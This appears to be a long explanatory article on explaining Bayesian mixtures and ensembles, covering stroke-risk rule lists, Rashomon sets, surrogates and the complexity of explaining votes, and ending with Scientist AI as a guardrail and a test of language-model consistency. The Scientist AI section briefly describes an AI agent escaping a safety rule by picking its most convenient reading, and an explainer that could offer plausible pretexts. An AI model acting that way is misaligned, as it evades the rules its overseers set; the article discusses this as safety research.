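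Letham and colleagues sampled the lists because there are far too many to weigh one by one. Their program starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes to move, add or remove a rule. It accepts or rejects each proposal so that, in the long run, every list appears in proportion to its weight. The average prediction of the sampled lists approximates the mixture's prediction.

To choose one list, Letham and colleagues calculated the average length of the sampled lists and the average number of conditions per rule, then took the heaviest list that matched both after rounding. They matched these averages because the heaviest list overall may be much shorter than a typical list. With 2,000 equally likely rules, there are about 2,000 times as many four-rule lists as three-rule lists. If both lengths have the same total prior probability, each three-rule list starts with about 2,000 times the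 weight of each four-rule list. A short list can then be the heaviest even when longer lists together hold most of the weight.

### The price of a single list

Letham and colleagues divided the patients into five groups, or folds, and tested each method on every fold after training it on the other four. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had a stroke received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

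| Method | Mean AUC | Standard deviation across folds |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Random forest (500 decision trees) | 0.774 | 0.013 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.010 |
| Single rule list | 0.756 | 0.007 |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | 0.014 |
| Single decision tree | 0.704 | 0.010 |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc | 0.677 | 0.007 |

Replacing the mixture with one readable list lowers the AUC by 0.019, which means the list correctly orders about 19 fewer of every 1,000 pairs of patients in which one had a stroke and the other did not. The single list keeps 65% of the mixture's improvement over CHADS₂.

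The gap is a little larger than the mixture's standard deviation across folds and almost three times the single list's. The gap's own variation from fold to fold matters more, but Letham and colleagues don't report it. Its standard deviation must lie between 0.008, if the two scores rise and fall together, and 0.022, if they move in opposite directions. With five folds, the gap is then between about two and five standard errors from zero. The higher figure is more plausible because both methods were tested on the same patients, but the calculation is rough because the folds share most of their training data.

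In separate experiments, the gap was 0.018 for the 8,368 women and 0.040 for the 4,218 men. Averaging may help more with fewer patients because more lists then remain plausible. Scores also varied more from fold to fold in these smaller groups, so the difference between men and women could be due to chance.

Part of the gap may arise because a single list is coarse. All five chosen lists had seven lines, so each could give only seven different risks, and many pairs of patients were tied. Averaging over many lists breaks most of these ties. When one list is exactly right, using it alone loses no accuracy. On a data set of finished tic-tac-toe boards, the chosen list contained the eight ways for X to win and classified every test board correctly, while a random forest was right 99% of the time.

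Letham and colleagues consider the full average no longer interpretable, but they suggest one could predict with it and show the user several rule lists as example explanations. Showing only some of the components can mislead, as it did with Mitchell's three hypotheses, because the lists shown may all give risks far from the mixture's estimate.

### Many lists of nearly equal accuracy

Letham and colleagues expect many lists to predict about equally well, which they see as an advantage because users can choose among them. The statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set consists of the models whose error is within a small margin of the lowest. According to *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026), finding every model in the set is not feasible, but users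 can choose from a sample by other criteria, such as readability, fairness or robustness.

These sets can be large. In *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), 100 tree-based models of driving scenes, trained with different random choices, all performed within 2% of one another. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that when so many models are equally good, accuracy need not be sacrificed for simplicity. In one of its examples, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, found that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs did equally well on test data. The stroke lists support this argument only in part, because the single list did about as well as some complex methods but not as well as the average of many lists.

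Models with the same accuracy can also have different explanations. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a "Rashomon quartet", four models that perform almost identically on an artificial data set but have significantly different explanations. The conditions that the stroke list leaves out may therefore still matter. Letham and colleagues found that the lists from the five folds had many rules in common, which is somewhat reassuring, although any two training sets shared three-quarters of their data. They recommend using the full posterior for results that stay stable when the data change slightly. *VAR* (2025) cites several methods that measure how much each input matters across the whole Rashomon set instead of in one model.

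A Rashomon set can include rule lists without substantial weight in the mixture. If one list's log loss is lower than another's by just 0.001 per patient, the likelihood ratio over 12,586 patients is about 290,000 to one in favor of the first. The second list therefore gets almost no weight, even though it is equally useful to a doctor.

### The median probability model

Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal predictive model selection*, asked which single model best replaces a Bayesian mixture of linear regressions, each with a different subset of the possible inputs. Under squared error, any single prediction has an expected loss of

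(expected loss of the mixture's mean) + (distance from the mixture's mean)²

So the best single replacement for the mixture is the model whose predictions are closest to the mixture's, whatever its weight. If three models predict 0, 5 and 10 and have weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the mixture predicts 5, so the best choice is the second model, even though the data have ruled it out. Barbieri and Berger show that this can happen with only two inputs.

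Comparing every model's predictions with the mixture's can take too much computation, so Barbieri and Berger looked for a method that needs only the weights. An input's inclusion probability is the total weight of the models that contain it. The median probability model consists of all the inputs whose inclusion probability is at least 1/2. They prove that it is the best single model under three conditions:

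1. The inputs are uncorrelated in future cases (strictly, the average product of any two is zero).
2. An input has the same estimated coefficient in every model that contains it.
3. The set of models allows every combination of inputs, or restricts them only by requiring that certain inputs bring certain others with them.

The proof is short. Let bᵢ be the coefficient of input i and pᵢ its inclusion probability. Models without the input give it a coefficient of zero, so its average coefficient in the mixture is pᵢbᵢ. A single model has to use either bᵢ or zero. Because the inputs are uncorrelated, the squared distance between the model's predictions and the mixture's is a separate sum over inputs:

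Σ qᵢbᵢ²(lᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the average square of input i, and lᵢ is 1 if the model includes that input and 0 if not. Each term is smallest with lᵢ = 1 if pᵢ is above one half and lᵢ = 0 if pᵢ is below. The third condition ensures that the resulting model is in the set.

A second theorem allows correlated inputs if each model in a sequence adds inputs to the one before. It assumes that future inputs resemble past ones and that the coefficients are proportional to the usual least-squares estimates. To find the model, one adds up the weights, starting with the smallest model, until the total reaches one half. This is why the model has "median" in its name.

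Barbieri and Berger also tried the method on a standard data set with 13 observations and four correlated inputs, to which neither theorem applies. The inclusion probabilities were 0.95, 0.73, 0.43 and 0.55, so the median model contains inputs 1, 2 and 4.

| Inputs in the model | Weight | Expected loss above the mixture's |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.275 | 8.19 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.191 | 0.18 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.171 | 1.21 |
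| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.050 | 0.47 |

The median model was still the best of all 16, and even a model with 5% of the weight was a far better substitute for the mixture than the heaviest model. As with the shortest program in Solomonoff induction, having the most weight does not make a component a good replacement for the mixture. In another test, Barbieri and Berger estimated a curve that none of the models could match exactly. The median model had a lower error than the heaviest model in eight of nine settings and the same error in the ninth. In three of the nine, it was slightly better than the mixture.

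The median model can fail when several inputs are nearly identical. Suppose that five models each contain a different one of five such inputs, all excellent predictors, and that a sixth model has no inputs. Each of the five models has a weight of about 0.2, so no input's total weight reaches one half, and the median model is the useless sixth one. Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*, conclude that correlation usually reduces the median model's accuracy a little, and less than it reduces the heaviest model's. For exact copies of an input, they show that under a suitable prior the relevant quantity is the probability that at least one copy belongs in the model.

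These theorems don't cover rule lists, because the risk on each line depends on which patients the earlier lines have already removed. But one could still apply the idea behind them by searching the sampled lists for the one whose predicted risks are closest to the mixture's. Letham and colleagues matched only the length and the number of conditions, so another list might have come closer to the mixture, and the smallest possible loss from using one readable list could be less than 0.019.

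### Surrogates

A surrogate can be a new model rather than a component of the mixture. Domingos (1998) built one for bagging, a method that trains many models on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. His method, CMM, uses the ensemble to label many artificial examples, adds the original data, and trains a single new rule set on everything. Over 26 data sets, the new rule sets kept an average of 60% of bagging's accuracy gain over one ordinary rule set. They were typically two to six times as complex as the ordinary ones.

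Woody, Carvalho and Murray (2019), in *Model interpretation through lower-dimensional posterior summarization*, do something similar for Bayesian models. They fit a flexible model, whose posterior is a mixture of many possible functions. They then draw functions from the posterior and find the closest simple function to each, such as a straight line. The spread of these simple functions shows how uncertain the summary is, without using the data a second time. *Lower-dimensional posterior density and cluster summaries for overparameterized Bayesian models* (2025) extends this approach from average predictions to whole probability densities.

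Woody and colleagues measure a summary's fidelity by the share of the variation in the full model's predictions that it reproduces:

summary R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between summary and model) / (sum of squared differences between the model's predictions and their average)

Woody and colleagues also report how much wider the prediction intervals become when the summary replaces the model. For a crime data set with 15 inputs, a summary with six inputs had an R² of about 95% and made the intervals about 5% wider. House prices in California were harder to summarize. A linear summary of a model with five inputs had an R² of 66%, and allowing curved effects raised this to 76%. They then fitted a small decision tree to the remaining differences between the model and the summary. The tree indicated that these differences were related to location, and treating longitude and latitude jointly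 raised the R² to 81%. Even this summary made the intervals about 35% wider.

An ensemble can also be copied exactly. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) do this for a forest of decision trees in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*. Together, the trees' thresholds divide the possible inputs into boxes, and the forest's vote is the same throughout each box. A single tree that separates boxes with different votes therefore reproduces the forest's vote on every input. Their algorithm finds the smallest such tree by building the smallest tree for each region from the smallest trees for its subregions. They tested it on six data sets, using forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves (end points) each.

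| | Average number of leaves | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forest, all ten trees together | 51.2 | 0.804 |
| Exact copy with the least depth | 567.0 | 0.804 |
| Exact copy with the fewest leaves | 227.1 | 0.804 |
| Pruned copy | 32.8 | 0.803 |

The exact copy needed only 12 leaves for one data set, fewer than the forest's 43, but 890 for a breast cancer data set. Many branches of the large copies cover cases that never occur in the data, including impossible ones such as pregnant men. Pruning removes every split that has no training example on one side, so the pruned tree agrees with the forest on all the training data but may disagree elsewhere.

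### Measuring the disagreement

One objection to surrogates is that they explain their own predictions, not the mixture's. Where a surrogate disagrees with the mixture, its reasons support a prediction that the mixture didn't make. Even where they agree, the reasons may differ. A surrogate might use old age where most of the mixture's lists use a diagnosis that is common among old people. The two would agree about most patients but not about a young patient with the diagnosis.

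Defenders can reply that one can measure the disagreement and report it with the surrogate, as Woody and colleagues do. This is a good reply if the measurement covers the right cases. On the breast cancer data, the pruned tree matched the forest on every training example, but its test accuracy was 0.946 against the forest's 0.953, so the two disagreed on at least 0.7% of the test cases. An overall figure also may not show where a surrogate is poor. In the housing model, a linear summary was much more faithful for Fresno than for greater Los Angeles.

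*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises a problem that remains even if the copy is perfect. A faithful explanation of one trained model describes an arbitrary member of a Rashomon set, and another training run could produce an equally good model that works differently inside. This matters less for a surrogate of a Bayesian mixture, because the mixture averages over many good models. But the surrogate doesn't contain the components' weights, so a reader can't use it to work out how new data would change the mixture's predictions.

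A hospital could predict stroke risk with the mixture and print the single list's estimate beside it. If the mixture gave 22% and the list gave 23.8% because of a mini-stroke, the doctor could reasonably accept the mini-stroke as the main reason. If the mixture gave 12% instead, the doctor would know that the list had missed something important about this patient.

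## How hard it is to explain a vote among readable classifiers

One way to explain a mixture without replacing it with a surrogate is to find, for each verdict, facts about the case that guarantee it. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study how much computation this takes when each member of an ensemble is easy to explain alone.

Every member votes yes or no. In majority voting, the verdict is yes if at least half of the members vote yes. In weighted voting, each member has a weight, which may be negative, and the verdict is yes if the weights of the members voting yes add up to at least zero. Mitchell's three hypotheses, weighted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, fit this form if we add a member that always votes yes with a weight of −0.5. The results therefore cover a Bayesian mixture's more probable answer to a yes-or-no question. Bassan and colleagues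 extend them to ensembles that average probabilities instead of votes.

### Two kinds of reason

Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, use a small example with three decision trees that vote on whether a patient has heart disease:

1. The first votes yes if the patient has both blocked arteries and chest pain.
2. The second votes yes if circulation is poor and weight is above 75.
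3. The third looks at circulation. If it is good, the tree votes yes for blocked arteries, and if it is poor, for chest pain.

A patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70 gets yes from the first and third trees, so the verdict is yes.

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values in this case determine the verdict, whatever values the other features take. Here, blocked arteries and chest pain together form a sufficient reason, though neither is enough alone. When both are present, the first and third trees vote yes whether circulation is good or poor.

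A contrastive reason is a set of features that could flip the verdict if they alone changed. Blocked arteries are a contrastive reason on their own, because without them only the third tree would vote yes. Every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, changing the contrastive features could flip the verdict while the sufficient reason stayed in place, so that reason would not be sufficient.

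Sufficient and contrastive reasons both refer to features of the case instead of components of the mixture. A reader who knows a sufficient reason can predict the verdict for every case that shares it, and a contrastive reason shows which changes to the case could alter the verdict. Neither shows how new data would shift the weights.

The complete list of a patient's features is always a sufficient reason, so the hard part is finding a short one. A sufficient reason is guaranteed to exist only when the list of features is fixed. According to *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026), whether sufficient explanations exist for graphs and strings depends on the classifier and on which parts of the input an explanation may select.

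### Easy for one member, hard for a vote

To check a proposed sufficient reason for a single tree, one follows every branch compatible with the fixed features and sees whether they all end in the same verdict. This takes no more steps than the tree has branches.

A linear model adds up the weights of the features that are present and votes yes if the total reaches a threshold. To check a reason for a yes vote, one sets every feature outside the reason to its worst value, which is absent if the feature's weight is positive and present if the weight is negative. If the vote is still yes, no other values of those features can change it.

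This shortcut fails for an ensemble, because the worst value for one member may be the best for another. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since 50 yes-or-no features have about 10¹⁵ combinations.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP contains those for which every no answer does. Checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for a verdict is in coNP, because a single counterexample proves that the features do not fix the verdict. The complete problems of a class are its hardest, in that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for the complete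 problems of NP or coNP.

The table combines the results of Bassan and colleagues with earlier ones.

| Task | One tree | One linear model | Ensemble of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | tractable | tractable | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest contrastive reason | tractable | tractable | NP-complete |
| Find the shortest sufficient reason | NP-complete | tractable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
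| Count how often the verdict survives | tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ contains problems with one search inside another. Finding the shortest sufficient reason for an ensemble's prediction requires searching through sets of features and, for each set, through all the values of the remaining features. Even if the inner search were instant, the outer one would remain. #P contains counting problems, such as counting how many combinations of values for the remaining features leave the prediction unchanged when a given set is fixed.

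Unlike with readable classifiers, voting among neural networks doesn't move the explanation problem into a harder complexity class. One can merge several networks into a larger network whose last layer counts the votes, so explaining the vote is the same kind of problem as explaining one network, which is already hard.

### Logical formulas as votes

The proof that votes are hard to explain turns a logical formula into an ensemble. Take the formula "(x and y) or (not x) or (not y)". It has three terms, and it is true if at least one of them is. For a formula with n terms, the construction works as follows:

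1. For each term, build a small tree that votes yes exactly when the term is true.
2. Add n − 1 members that always vote yes.
3. The ensemble now has 2n − 1 members, so a yes verdict needs n votes.

The added members supply n − 1 of these votes, and any true term supplies the last one, so the verdict is yes exactly when the formula is true. If the empty set is a sufficient reason for yes, the verdict is yes whatever the features are, so the formula is always true. The example formula is always true because either x and y both hold or at least one of them fails. In general, deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete.

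Izza and Marques-Silva used this construction for random forests, which are collections of decision trees trained on random parts of the data. Bassan and colleagues extended it to every kind of member that can test whether certain features have certain values, including linear models. The problem stays coNP-complete even if no term has more than three conditions, so limiting every tree to three features doesn't make the vote tractable to explain.

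Two linear models are enough to make a vote hard to explain. Suppose there are four features, with values 3, 5, 8 and 14, and each model adds up the values of the features that are present. The first model votes yes if the total is below 12, and the second votes yes if it is above 12. Ties count as yes, so the verdict is no only if the total is exactly 12. No selection of these numbers adds up to 12, so the verdict is always yes. If the target were 13 instead, selecting 5 and 8 would give a no. Deciding whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to a target is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete, so checking a sufficient reason for two linear models is coNP-complete.

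This result depends on numbers with many digits. If the numbers are small, a list of all the totals reached so far stays short, so two linear models with small whole-number weights are easy to check, however many features they have.

A few trees are also manageable. All cases that reach the same leaf in every tree get the same votes. Three trees with 30 leaves each have at most 27,000 combinations of leaves, and a computer can check them all. With 100 trees of this size, the number of combinations has 148 digits. For any fixed number of trees, the first, second and fourth tasks in the table are tractable, although the exponent in the polynomial time bound grows with the number of trees. Finding the shortest sufficient reason remains NP-hard, as it is for one tree.

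Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones for computing explanations. A person who wants to read the trees might prefer many shallow ones.

### A verdict that ignores most of its members

A vote can also be simpler than the list of its members. Let one member vote yes if a is 1, the second if b is 1, and the third if b is 0.

| a | b | Member "a" | Member "b" | Member "not b" | Verdict |
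|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| 0 | 0 | no | no | yes | no |

The second and third members always vote oppositely, so the verdict equals a. The value a = 1 is therefore a sufficient reason for yes, but it guarantees the vote of only one member. The other yes comes from "b" in the first row and from "not b" in the second, so the majority is not always the same two members. Changing b never changes the verdict, but a reader who learns that "a" and "b" outvoted "not b" will naturally think that b mattered.

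With 50 copies each of "b" and "not b", the member "a" has less than 1% of the votes and still decides every case. The verdict can also equal a when no single member does. Suppose the members are "a and c", "a and not c", and one that always votes yes. If a is 1, exactly one of the first two votes yes, so yes wins by two votes to one. If a is 0, neither does, and yes loses. "The verdict is a" is a complete explanation of this ensemble, but one can't find it by looking for a member that makes the same predictions.

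### How many members settle a vote

An explanation by components has to list enough members to settle the vote. With m equally weighted members, a strict majority is m/2 rounded down, plus one, as *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) defines it. For 100 trees, this is 51, because 50 could still end in a tie. (Under the rule that ties count as yes, 50 are enough for a yes but not for a no.)

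Reading 51 trees is enough to establish the verdict only if someone picks out trees that agree with it. If 60 of the 100 trees vote yes, a reader who goes through the trees in random order needs about 84 on average to find 51 yes votes. With unequal weights, a single member can settle the vote, as C could in the third round of the rotating example under Bayesian weights.

Explaining 51 votes requires giving the reasons for each one. If each tree tests up to eight features before voting, the explanation can contain 408 conditions, some of them repeated. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) notes that Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, called tracing a vote of 100 trees a "Herculean task".

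### Majoritary reasons

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, propose a compromise between listing trees and listing features. A majoritary reason is a set of features whose values fix the votes of one particular majority of trees, and removing any feature from the set loses that guarantee. In the heart disease example, blocked arteries and chest pain fix the votes of the first and third trees, so they are both a majoritary reason and a sufficient reason.

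In the first row of the table for a and b, the only majoritary reason is "a = 1 and b = 1", which settles the votes of "a" and "b". It includes b, although b is irrelevant to the verdict. A majoritary reason can include many more irrelevant features. Suppose that one tree votes yes if an odd number of five features are present, a second votes yes if an even number are, and a third always votes yes. The verdict is always yes, so the shortest sufficient reason is empty. But a majoritary reason must settle the vote of at least one of the first two trees, which requires fixing all five features. Audemard and colleagues use the same construction to prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

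One example is a forest of three trees that recognizes *Cattleya* orchids from four features. For a plant that has all four, fragrant flowers and sympodial growth (growth from side shoots) together are a sufficient reason, while each of the three majoritary reasons contains three features.

Majoritary reasons are much cheaper to find. One starts with all the features of the case and goes through them in turn, dropping a feature if the rest still settle the votes of a majority of trees. Each check looks at the trees separately, which is fast. The same procedure also finds a sufficient reason if one checks the joint verdict instead, but then every step poses a coNP-complete problem. Finding the shortest majoritary reason is NP-complete, against Σ₂ᵖ-complete for the shortest sufficient reason. (The Σ₂ᵖ result also appeared in the 2021 paper, but Bassan and colleagues found a gap in its proof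 and supplied a new one.)

Audemard and colleagues compared the methods on 15 data sets, with 250 cases from each and a limit of ten minutes per explanation. They found the shortest sufficient reason for only 10 of the 3,750 cases, all in the same data set. The majoritary reasons were usually slightly shorter than the sufficient reasons they found, even though every majoritary reason guarantees the verdict and so contains a sufficient reason. This was possible because the sufficient reasons in the comparison were not the shortest ones. No feature could be dropped from them, but a case can have many such reasons of different lengths. For majoritary reasons, the researchers also tried 50 random orders of dropping features and kept the shortest result. The comparison therefore shows that majoritary reasons are practical, but it does not show that requiring a fixed majority makes explanations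 shorter.

A search for the shortest majoritary reason gave clearly shorter explanations. It finished within the time limit on a data set about whether students find jobs, where the forest had 25 trees, but not on images of the digits 4 and 9, with 85 trees and 5,000 features. Even there, the best reasons it had found after ten seconds were much shorter than the sufficient reasons.

### Worst cases and ordinary forests

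The hardness results describe the worst case, and forests trained on real data may be far from it. Izza and Marques-Silva tested this with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. They write a formula that is true when the features in the proposed reason keep their values but the forest's prediction changes. If the solver proves that no values satisfy the formula, the reason is sufficient. They then remove features one at a time until removing any other would make the reason insufficient.

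With forests of 100 trees, this method took less than a second per case on average on all but three of 32 data sets, using an ordinary laptop. It was faster than Anchor, a popular method that offers no guarantee, for over 96% of the 8,746 cases. Researchers have since extended the approach to boosted trees, whose outputs are added with different weights, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

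CoNP-completeness has not stopped people from explaining forests of ordinary size, but the theory still predicts fairly well which explanations are hard to compute. Solvers quickly find sufficient reasons from which no feature can be removed. Finding the shortest sufficient reason belongs to a harder complexity class, and Audemard and colleagues could not do it in almost all of the cases they tried.

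Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, compute every sufficient reason for a verdict. They first convert the forest into a logical circuit, which took from under a second to almost an hour for each possible verdict. In 13 of their 19 data sets, a verdict had fewer than seven sufficient reasons on average. In one data set on radar signals, with 34 features and only 16 trees, the average was 761. All of these reasons are correct, but a person who receives only one can't tell that hundreds of others exist, or that a feature missing from it appears in many of them. The contrastive reasons were short. In every data set, changing fewer than two features on average was enough to flip the verdict.

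### Computation and understanding

Bassan and colleagues call a model interpretable if a computer can explain its decisions efficiently, which they note can differ widely from whether a person can understand it. By their standard, a tree with a million leaves is interpretable for most kinds of explanation, because the time is measured against the size of the tree. But a computer can fully analyze any vote on ten yes-or-no features by trying all 1,024 cases, even if the members belong to a class whose votes are hard to explain in general.

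A reason that guarantees the verdict can also be too long to read. Suppose a linear model votes yes if at least 40 of 100 features are present, and a case has all of them. Any such reason must then list at least 40 features. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) discusses a weaker kind of reason, which only has to preserve the verdict with high probability and can be arbitrarily shorter. If each feature is independently present with probability 1/2, the model votes yes 98% of the time, so at that level of confidence the shortest reason is empty and gives the reader no information about this case.

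Sufficient reasons also don't show how close the vote was. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that they guarantee only the predicted class. A reason that ensures a majority of 100 trees is equally valid whether 51 or 99 of them vote yes. This matters little to someone who needs only the predicted class, but a doctor weighing a treatment needs the mixture's probability.

Measuring understanding takes experiments with people. In one study, *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026), participants learned to classify cacti from examples with explanations. Some participants' explanations grouped details together, some left out irrelevant details, some did both and some did neither. Participants then classified six new cacti without any explanation. One could test sufficient reasons the same way, by checking whether people who have read a few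 can predict the ensemble's next verdict.

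## Scientist AI and averaging over explicit theories

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to answer questions without having goals of its own. It would average over many explicit theories of how the world works to supply probabilities for decisions such as whether to give a treatment or let an AI system act. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing it. Bengio and his coauthors expect people to be able to read the theories. If they are right, any difficulty in explaining the system's answers must come from something other than the individual theories.

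### A world model and an inference machine

Scientist AI has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that could explain the data. Each theory is a causal model, a set of statements in ordinary or formal language with links from causes to effects. A theory's weight is its posterior probability, based on a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to describe the theory, much like the universal prior in Solomonoff induction. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories.

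Nobody could calculate this average exactly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone who finds wet grass and wonders whether it has rained. Estimating how likely rain is to wet the grass is easy. Estimating how likely it is that it rained, given that the grass is wet, requires considering everything else that could have wet it, such as snow or a sprinkler, in every combination of circumstances and under every theory. They would therefore use a neural network as the inference machine. The world model generates imaginary cases from its theories, and the network learns from them to estimate the average directly. Training takes a lot of computation, but each answer is then fast. In principle, more computation brings the answers ever closer to the exact average without more real data.

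Researchers have so far tested the methods for sampling theories only on short theories in single domains. A search can also miss a good theory. Bengio and colleagues would have the system consider every theory that scientists have proposed, which helps only if somebody has thought of the right one.

### Why average

Suppose that an AI agent managing a town's water supply proposes a cheaper disinfectant, and that three theories fit the data so far:

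| Theory of the new disinfectant | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It behaves like the old one | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| It loses strength in hot weather | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| It dissolves lead from old pipes | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| Average | | 0.091 | |

A system that used only the theory with the most weight would put the probability of harm at 0.01, a ninth of the average. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training encourages this kind of overconfidence. When several theories explain the data equally well, a network can score just as well by assigning all the probability to one of them, and that theory may leave out a danger. Averaging includes the danger in the estimate in proportion to the weight of the theories that predict it.

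They apply the same argument to instructions. If a safety rule has several plausible readings, the average includes all of them, so an AI agent can't escape the rule by choosing the most convenient one. Scientist AI could then serve as a guardrail that blocks another system's action when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold.

The average protects only against dangers that some theory in the mixture predicts. If the search had missed the lead theory, the other two would have weights of 0.625 and 0.375, and the average would be 0.014.

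### Readable theories and unreadable answers

Bengio and colleagues expect the world model to favor theories that are short, fit the data and take little computation to use. Scientists have similar preferences, so the leading theories should resemble scientific ones, with concise causal mechanisms written in words or mathematics. Where no human theory exists, the world model could break a problem into many small mechanisms with a few variables each. A "theory" could consist of the parameters of a trained predictor, but its length would give it a very low prior.

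A short theory is not always enough to understand a prediction, as the Scientist AI paper's own example of Go shows. The rules fit on a page of code, but someone can read all of them and still have no idea why a strong program's move is good.

The preference for theories that take little computation to use also changes what a weight means. If the network can't compute what a theory implies, it underestimates how well that theory fits the data. So Bengio and colleagues expect chemistry to outweigh quantum physics in predictions about large molecules, although chemistry is only an approximation. The favored theories should be more familiar to people, but anyone who read the weights as the probability that each theory is true would conclude that quantum physics is probably false.

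They accept that the answers may be less readable than the theories. Users could question the system about its leading explanations, but its intuitive answer, which is often more precise, "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare the system to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but relies in daily life on quick intuitions that are hard to put into words. As a remedy, they propose letting users ask for more and more detail about any part of an explanation.

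Either the averaging or the network that approximates it could make an answer hard to explain, even without the other. A Go program uses a single known theory, so there is nothing to average, but its network's choices are still opaque. The disinfectant example needs no network, because anyone can multiply and add the numbers in the table. But if there were thousands of theories with nothing in common, the average would be hard to explain even if a computer had calculated it exactly.

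Asking for more detail helps with the network, because a user can then check the steps from a theory to its prediction. It doesn't help with the averaging if all the detail concerns the heaviest theory. A fuller account of why the disinfectant might behave like the old one still explains an estimate of 0.01, not 0.091. Even the two heaviest theories together only place the average between 0.011 and 0.211. The user would have to ask which theories contribute most to the average. In this case, the theory about lead has the smallest weight but supplies 88% of the average.

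### The Predictor and the Explainer

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version of the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its core is the Predictor, a network that estimates the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the output is 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. The training data separate facts, such as measurements and proofs, from what people have said. A newspaper report is recorded as the fact that the newspaper made a claim, and the Predictor has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true.

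The Predictor can answer a question directly or use a second network called the Explainer, which proposes statements that bear on the question but that nobody has observed to be true or false. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are to be true and how likely the answer would be in each case, and the system averages the results.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, has a small example of such an average. The question is whether a textile plant will close, and a newspaper, the Gazette, reports that it won't. The Gazette may be careful or careless. Given its record and the other reports, it is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the probability of closure is

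0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Neither case gives 0.307, but a reader can redo the sum and see that the estimate would fall to 0.114 if the Gazette turned out to be careful. The explanation is short because it averages over the two possible answers to one relevant question rather than over complete theories of the world. In Scientist AI, all four numbers on the left would still come from the network. The user can follow the averaging, but can't see how the network arrived at those numbers without asking about each one in turn.

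The Explainer picks a few statements out of an enormous number, so the averaged answer is an approximation. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth. They address the concern that it could supply plausible pretexts by arguing that the estimates for its statements affect the answer, and that training penalizes estimates that are inconsistent with one another. They concede that the network could contain beliefs that no statement expresses.

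This reply covers only averaged answers. A direct answer doesn't pass through the Explainer's statements, so those statements account for it only if averaging would give the same number. Training is supposed to make the two answers match, but the paper is theoretical, and nobody has yet reported a trained Predictor that could confirm this.

### Comparing direct and averaged answers

Potash tested whether language models' answers are already consistent in this way. Each test item contains a few records and a question whose answer depends on an unstated cause or fact. This might be whether a source is careful, which of three faults a machine has, or whether one part of a longer claim is true. In separate prompts, and without seeing its earlier answers, the model estimates the probability of the outcome, the probability of each possibility, and the probability of the outcome given each possibility.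 Some items state all the rates, while others use only words such as "usually". Every question has a known correct probability.

Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. Potash measured the gap between each direct answer and the model's own average in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Some items came in three wordings, so Potash could estimate how much of the gap persists when the wording changes.

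| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Averaged answer closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 40% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 49% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 39% |
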